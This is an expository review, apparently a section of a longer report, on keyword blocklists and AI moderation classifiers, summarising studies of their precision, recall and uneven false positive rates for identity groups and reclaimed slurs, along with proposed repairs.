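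The classifier cleared many of the documents that the list matched. In the last and most scientific portion of the training text, the list matched 9.4% of documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of them even though the researchers had set it to reject anything that scored above 0.0105 out of 1. For another model, they raised this cut-off to 0.5. In the main body of web text, the list matched 8.4% of documents, and the classifier then rejected only 0.94% of all documents. If the classifier was correct, the list's precision was about 11%. Its precision on the researchers' test documents was much higher, at 44% to 58%, but more than a third of those documents were on the topic.

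The list also reduced the computation needed to run the classifier, because it cleared about 92% of the web text on its own. All the filtering together took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

This arrangement works because the list's recall was 98%, and a system that uses a list as a gate can't have higher recall than the list itself. Virology is hard to write about without its vocabulary, but people can easily write hatefully about immigrants without using a listed word. The people who wrote the biology papers also weren't trying to get past a filter.

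O'Brien and colleagues did not measure differences between groups of people. Their results suggest that a second check can clear many harmless matches, but a platform would still have to find out whether it does so equally across groups, especially since some guardrail models tend to flag the same sentences as a list does.

### How many keywords to pay for

A platform that uses keywords to decide which messages a language model reads can keep adding keywords until it reaches its budget. Fithian and Skobelev (2025), in *DELM*, show how to measure the gain from each addition. Their task was to find mentions of commodities in transcripts of companies' calls with investors. A program chose keywords one at a time, always adding the one that most increased recall on four-fifths of the records. For each set of keywords, they estimated the cost of running the language model on the matching paragraphs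 and the share of commodity mentions it would find, both on those records and on the remaining fifth.

The result is a curve that a platform could use to see how much recall a given budget buys. (The curve says little about how quickly the returns diminish, because Fithian and Skobelev fitted it with a formula that doesn't allow them to increase.)

If a platform applied the same procedure to abuse, it could leave a small group with no protection. Suppose that 900 abusive messages are about group C and 100 are about group D. Adding a slur that appears in 10% of the messages about C would catch 90 more messages, and adding one that appears in 80% of those about D would catch 80 more. The program would choose the first slur, and if the budget then ran out, recall would be 10% for C and zero for D. The platform could instead choose whichever keyword most helps the group with the lowest recall,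 though it would then catch less abuse overall. Fithian and Skobelev had no groups to compare, so this variant is untested.

### A list at its best

Some lists are much more accurate than the ones described so far. In *FLAME*, Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues (2025) built one for a medical chatbot. The system reduces each word to its dictionary form, splits the message into words and phrases of up to three words, and looks for exact matches among at least 100,000 banned entries.

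The developers first chose topics to ban, including terrorism and politics but also cooking and programming, which were off-topic for a medical service. They had a language model write messages about each topic and collected words and phrases from those messages. Then they checked the entries against 20,000 harmless messages and deleted every entry that matched any of them, a step the general-purpose free lists lack.

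On a test set of 9,178 messages, the list had a precision of 98.7%, a recall of 90.9% and a false positive rate of 1.38%. Checking a message took 4.3 milliseconds on average and used a tenth of a processor core. To change the banned topics, the developers could rebuild the whole list in a few hours on one processor.

The precision would be much lower in an ordinary chat, because 54% of the test messages were about banned topics. If 1% of messages were about banned topics, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 40%. The developers also tested their own system on topics they had picked. Banned topics like cooking have a more distinctive vocabulary than contempt for a group of people.

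Bakulin and colleagues learned from running the system that users judge a whole conversation, and one wrong block can spoil it. The chance of at least one wrong block rises with the number of messages, just as the chance of a match rises with the length of a text. If mistakes are independent, a false positive rate of 1% per message gives a 4.9% chance of at least one wrong block over five messages. In practice, the share of chats with a reported error was only about 1.8 times the rate per message, which the developers attributed to most people using the service for safe topics.

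This build-up matters more when false positive rates differ between groups. In the earlier example, the list wrongly flagged 3.8% of group A's harmless messages and 0.2% of group B's. Someone in group A who sends 20 harmless messages has a 54% chance of losing at least one, compared with 4% for someone in group B. Most people in group B would rarely notice a filter that people in group A run into regularly.

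Bakulin and colleagues did not test whether their list worked equally well for different groups of users.

### Five commercial services

A platform can also replace its blocklist with a commercial classifier. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. The table shows their results on two datasets: Civil Comments, where the abuse is mostly explicit, and ToxiGen, where it is mostly implicit. Half of each dataset is hateful or toxic, and half is harmless.

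| Service | Recall, Civil Comments | False positive rate, Civil Comments | Recall, ToxiGen | False positive rate, ToxiGen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 92% | 8% | 48% | 7% |
| Google | 98% | 58% | 65% | 39% |
| Microsoft | 72% | 20% | 36% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 17% | 67% | 6% |
| Perspective API | 79% | 3% | 25% | 1% |

OpenAI's 67% is probably a misprint. The published accuracy for that test, 70.3%, implies a recall of about 46%.

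Every service caught less of the implicit abuse than of the explicit abuse, so replacing a list with one of these services would not close that gap. Part of the problem is the score at which the services flag a statement. Perspective API caught only a quarter of the hateful ToxiGen statements, but it would score a randomly chosen hateful statement above a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. Lowering the cut-off would catch more of the implicit hate but also produce more wrong flags. Hartmann and colleagues want the companies to give customers better guidance on setting it.

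Changing the cut-off wouldn't fix a service that can't tell hateful from harmless statements about a particular group. On a ranking measure where guessing scores 50%, Microsoft's service scored 71% for ToxiGen statements about women but 49% for those about LGBTQIA+ people. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jews, 200 of which were harmless. It therefore wrongly flagged at least 185 harmless statements, hardly better than a blocklist containing the word "Jewish". OpenAI's service was much more even, scoring between 82% and 93% for the eight groups.

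The groups' statements might differ in difficulty, so Hartmann and colleagues also tested sentences in which they changed only the identity, from a minority to the corresponding majority. Harmless sentences usually scored higher when they named the minority. This was true of LGBTQIA+ terms on every service, and "gay" alone raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to push many harmless sentences above the threshold for flagging. Terms for Latino people often scored slightly lower than "white".

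This is good evidence that the services react to identity terms themselves, the same mistake a crude blocklist makes. An analysis of individual words supports this, finding that "gay", "jews" and "hindu" were among those that contributed most to wrong flags, while "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped hateful statements pass.

Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the errors. Between 19% and 28% of each service's misses were implicit hate. Other misses used names for a group that the service didn't seem to recognize, including an old slur for Jews that Amazon's service missed. A list would catch that slur, which is a reason to keep a short list of unambiguous slurs even in front of a good classifier. The two researchers also judged that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses weren't hateful, so the labels in these collections somewhat exaggerate the services' failures.

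Hartmann and colleagues did not run a blocklist on the same texts, so their audit can't show whether these services treat groups more or less equally than a list would. In the tests on web text, two of the classifiers had a wider relative gap between women and men than the Shutterstock list did.

### Whose harmless writing gets flagged

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked only at wrong flags. They ran more than 560,000 texts through five systems, two of which were language models (Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with moderation instructions). Most were online comments and posts. About 24,000 texts resembled what people ask AI systems to write, and many of these were summaries of films and television episodes. The researchers counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable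 for teenagers.

Their main measure is a ratio:

*speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about a group ÷ false positive rate for all texts*

For Google and Perspective API, which return scores, the comparison used median scores instead. The table shows the most affected of nine groups for each system.

| System | Comments and posts | Stories and other AI-style text |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | LGBT people, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
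| Google | Non-Christians, 1.20 | Non-Christians, 3.58 |
| OpenAI | Non-Christians, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christians, 2.35 |
| Claude | White people, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

Men and white people also appear in this table, which may seem odd. The wrongly flagged summaries often described shootings and other screen violence, so the ratio for men may reflect the plots of films about men more than the word "man". Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. The same problem affects the figures for minorities, because a news comment about Muslims is more likely than most to be part of an argument about war.

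A ratio also hides the size of the problem. OpenAI wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless AI-style texts, so 5.05 times that is about 15%. Claude wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless comments and posts. (Its ratio of 1.97 for white people can't come from the same pooled texts, since 1.97 times 60% is more than 100%. The researchers may have averaged over collections.)

The systems were more likely to wrongly flag texts for self-harm if they were about disability, for sexual content if they were about LGBT or straight people, and for hate if they were about non-Christian religions. A platform that replaced a list of sexual terms with one of these systems could therefore keep removing harmless posts by gay people, for much the same stated reason.

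### Language models and reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case for a list, and the one where a model that uses context should help most. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight models and Perspective API on the 300 posts from the earlier study by Chance and colleagues. Four of the models are made for moderation and four for general use. Each had to classify the slur in a post as reclaimed or derogatory.

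The researchers used Cohen's kappa to compare each system's answers with the majority view of the annotators. Across all three slurs, agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was worst for the N-word, for which nearly every system scored below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the systems' instructions.

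WildGuard, a guardrail model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs, so on these posts it was no better than a blocklist. Its makers designed it mainly to recognize harmful requests to a chatbot, and Chance and Chang counted a post as derogatory if WildGuard classified it as a harmful request. Their result shows that a platform shouldn't use WildGuard to review slurs.

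Adding definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" improved the results of four models but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma, a Google model, improved the most after the researchers added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to a general drop in its scores and warn that it could now miss more real abuse. But the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, so ShieldGemma may have become slightly better at distinguishing them from derogatory ones.

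The audit probably understates what the models can do, partly because the first set of instructions gave them a harder task than the annotators had. The annotators judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, but the first set didn't mention the author. The second set added both this assumption and the definitions, so it is unclear which caused the improvements. Moderators usually don't know who the author is either, so the low agreement under the first set is still a concern for moderation.

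The annotators also disagreed a good deal among themselves, which limits how closely any system could match them. The result for OpenAI's moderation service, one of the two that beat the 59%, is hard to interpret because the paper describes the service in one place as returning scores and in another as writing explanations of its decisions.

The models, which include GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, are also old, and all but OpenAI's two have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The best models at the end of 2026 are much more capable and may classify these posts more accurately, especially if they are given the surrounding conversation. The services Hartmann and colleagues tested may also have improved since 2024. But many platforms choose small models for their speed and price, and in the earlier tests on Twitch messages, open models of this generation wrongly flagged about as many harmless messages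 as AutoMod, or more.

Many platforms will have to choose a replacement soon because Perspective API is being retired, according to Chance and Chang. In 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day, and its customers included *The New York Times*. It treated reclaimed slurs badly, but Proebsting and colleagues found its results the most even overall in their audit, and they credit its developers' long attention to the problem. The possible replacements vary so much that whether a post containing a reclaimed slur stays up may depend mostly on which one the platform chose.

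### Repairs that nobody has properly tested

*Sending matches to review* is the most obvious fix for a blocking filter. Chance and Chang recommend automating only decisions that don't depend on who is speaking and leaving the rest to people, but they didn't test this. An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports the general idea, but it used technical documents and didn't compare groups.

The choice of reviewer may matter more than the decision to have one. If WildGuard reviewed every match on a reclaimed slur, the platform would delete the same reclaimed posts as before, but more slowly. A human reviewer who uses the list's definition of a word can produce the same result, as in the "tugeges" case. A platform could test whether its reviewers make a difference by sending them a random half of its matches, deleting the rest as usual, and having members of the affected groups judge a sample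 from each half.

*Separate lists for separate contexts* would let a gay gaming channel allow a word that a general news site blocks. Bakulin and colleagues' list shows that tailoring can work, since "drug" and "alcohol" are ordinary words on a medical service. But they didn't compare it with a general list on the same messages, and no published experiment seems to do so for slurs. Separate lists also shift work onto the people who run each community. A small server may have too few messages for its volunteers to tell which entries cause trouble, and they may keep the default list.

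*Testing harmless uses group by group* would extend the step that made Bakulin and colleagues' list so precise. They checked entries against 20,000 harmless messages without regard to who wrote them. Suppose a phrase has a harmless meaning that appears once in every 50,000 messages. There is a 67% chance that none of the 20,000 messages contains this use, in which case the phrase stays on the list. If everyone who uses the phrase belongs to a group that writes 1% of all messages, the harmless use appears once in every 500 of that group's messages. A sample of 2,000 harmless messages from the group would have a 98% chance of containing it.

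The sample is small, but a platform would have to collect it without guessing people's identities from their posts. It could ask communities run by a group's own members to volunteer messages. It would also need a less strict rule than deleting any entry that matches one harmless message, because that rule would remove every reclaimed slur from the list and expose the group to people who use those words as insults. For such words, the test can only measure how much harmless speech the list catches. This repair is also untested.

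### Repairs to classifiers

The fixes with the most evidence are for classifiers that might replace a blocklist or run after it. OpenAI trained its moderation system partly on sentences made by a program that puts different identity terms into the same phrases. When Proebsting and colleagues tested the system on sentences of this kind, it wrongly flagged almost none for most groups, but it flagged sentences about LGBT people at 3.6 times the overall rate and sentences about straight people at 1.8 times.

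The system's success on template sentences carried over only partly to ordinary writing. The ratio for non-Christians was 0.1 on the templates but 2.19 on the comments and posts as a whole. The system seems to have learned that words like "Muslim" are harmless in short, simple sentences, but it still overreacted to longer texts about Muslims and other non-Christians.

Twitter tried a different fix before it became X. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2023), Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues at Twitter audited a classifier that the company used to decide which English tweets not to recommend to people who didn't follow the author. They chose which words to examine by looking at the classifier's mistakes, whereas most audits of this kind start with a list of identity terms that the auditors expect to cause errors.

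They compared the classifier's decisions with those of five human annotators per tweet. Then they trained a simple second model to predict from a tweet's words whether the classifier had wrongly flagged it, and examined the 350 words, out of a vocabulary of 6,313, that raised the prediction most. These included "gay", "muslim", "deaf" and "black", as expected, but also "girl" and "islam", which an established test set lacked. The 350 also included reclaimed slurs, words like "racist" that people use to object to abuse, and the names of countries such as Palestine and Ethiopia.

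To correct the problem, they added roughly 45,000 tweets, most of them harmless, to a training set of about 515,000 and retrained the classifier. For each keyword, they measured how often the classifier scored abusive tweets without the word higher than harmless tweets containing it. These measures improved without a large loss in overall performance.

This is the best evidence for any of the repairs, because the researchers tested it on a real company's classifier and real tweets, and it required no data about users' race, religion or sexuality. A platform could audit a blocklist the same way, and more easily, since it already knows which word caused each match. It would only have to sample each entry's matches and count how many the reviewers judged harmless.

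The method repeats the annotators' mistakes. If most of the five annotators misread a reclaimed slur as an insult, the audit records a correct decision and the word goes unnoticed. The method also excludes words that appear in fewer than one in 5,000 tweets. This reduces statistical noise but can leave out the vocabulary of small communities, so a platform would have to sample their posts separately to find the mistakes that affect them.
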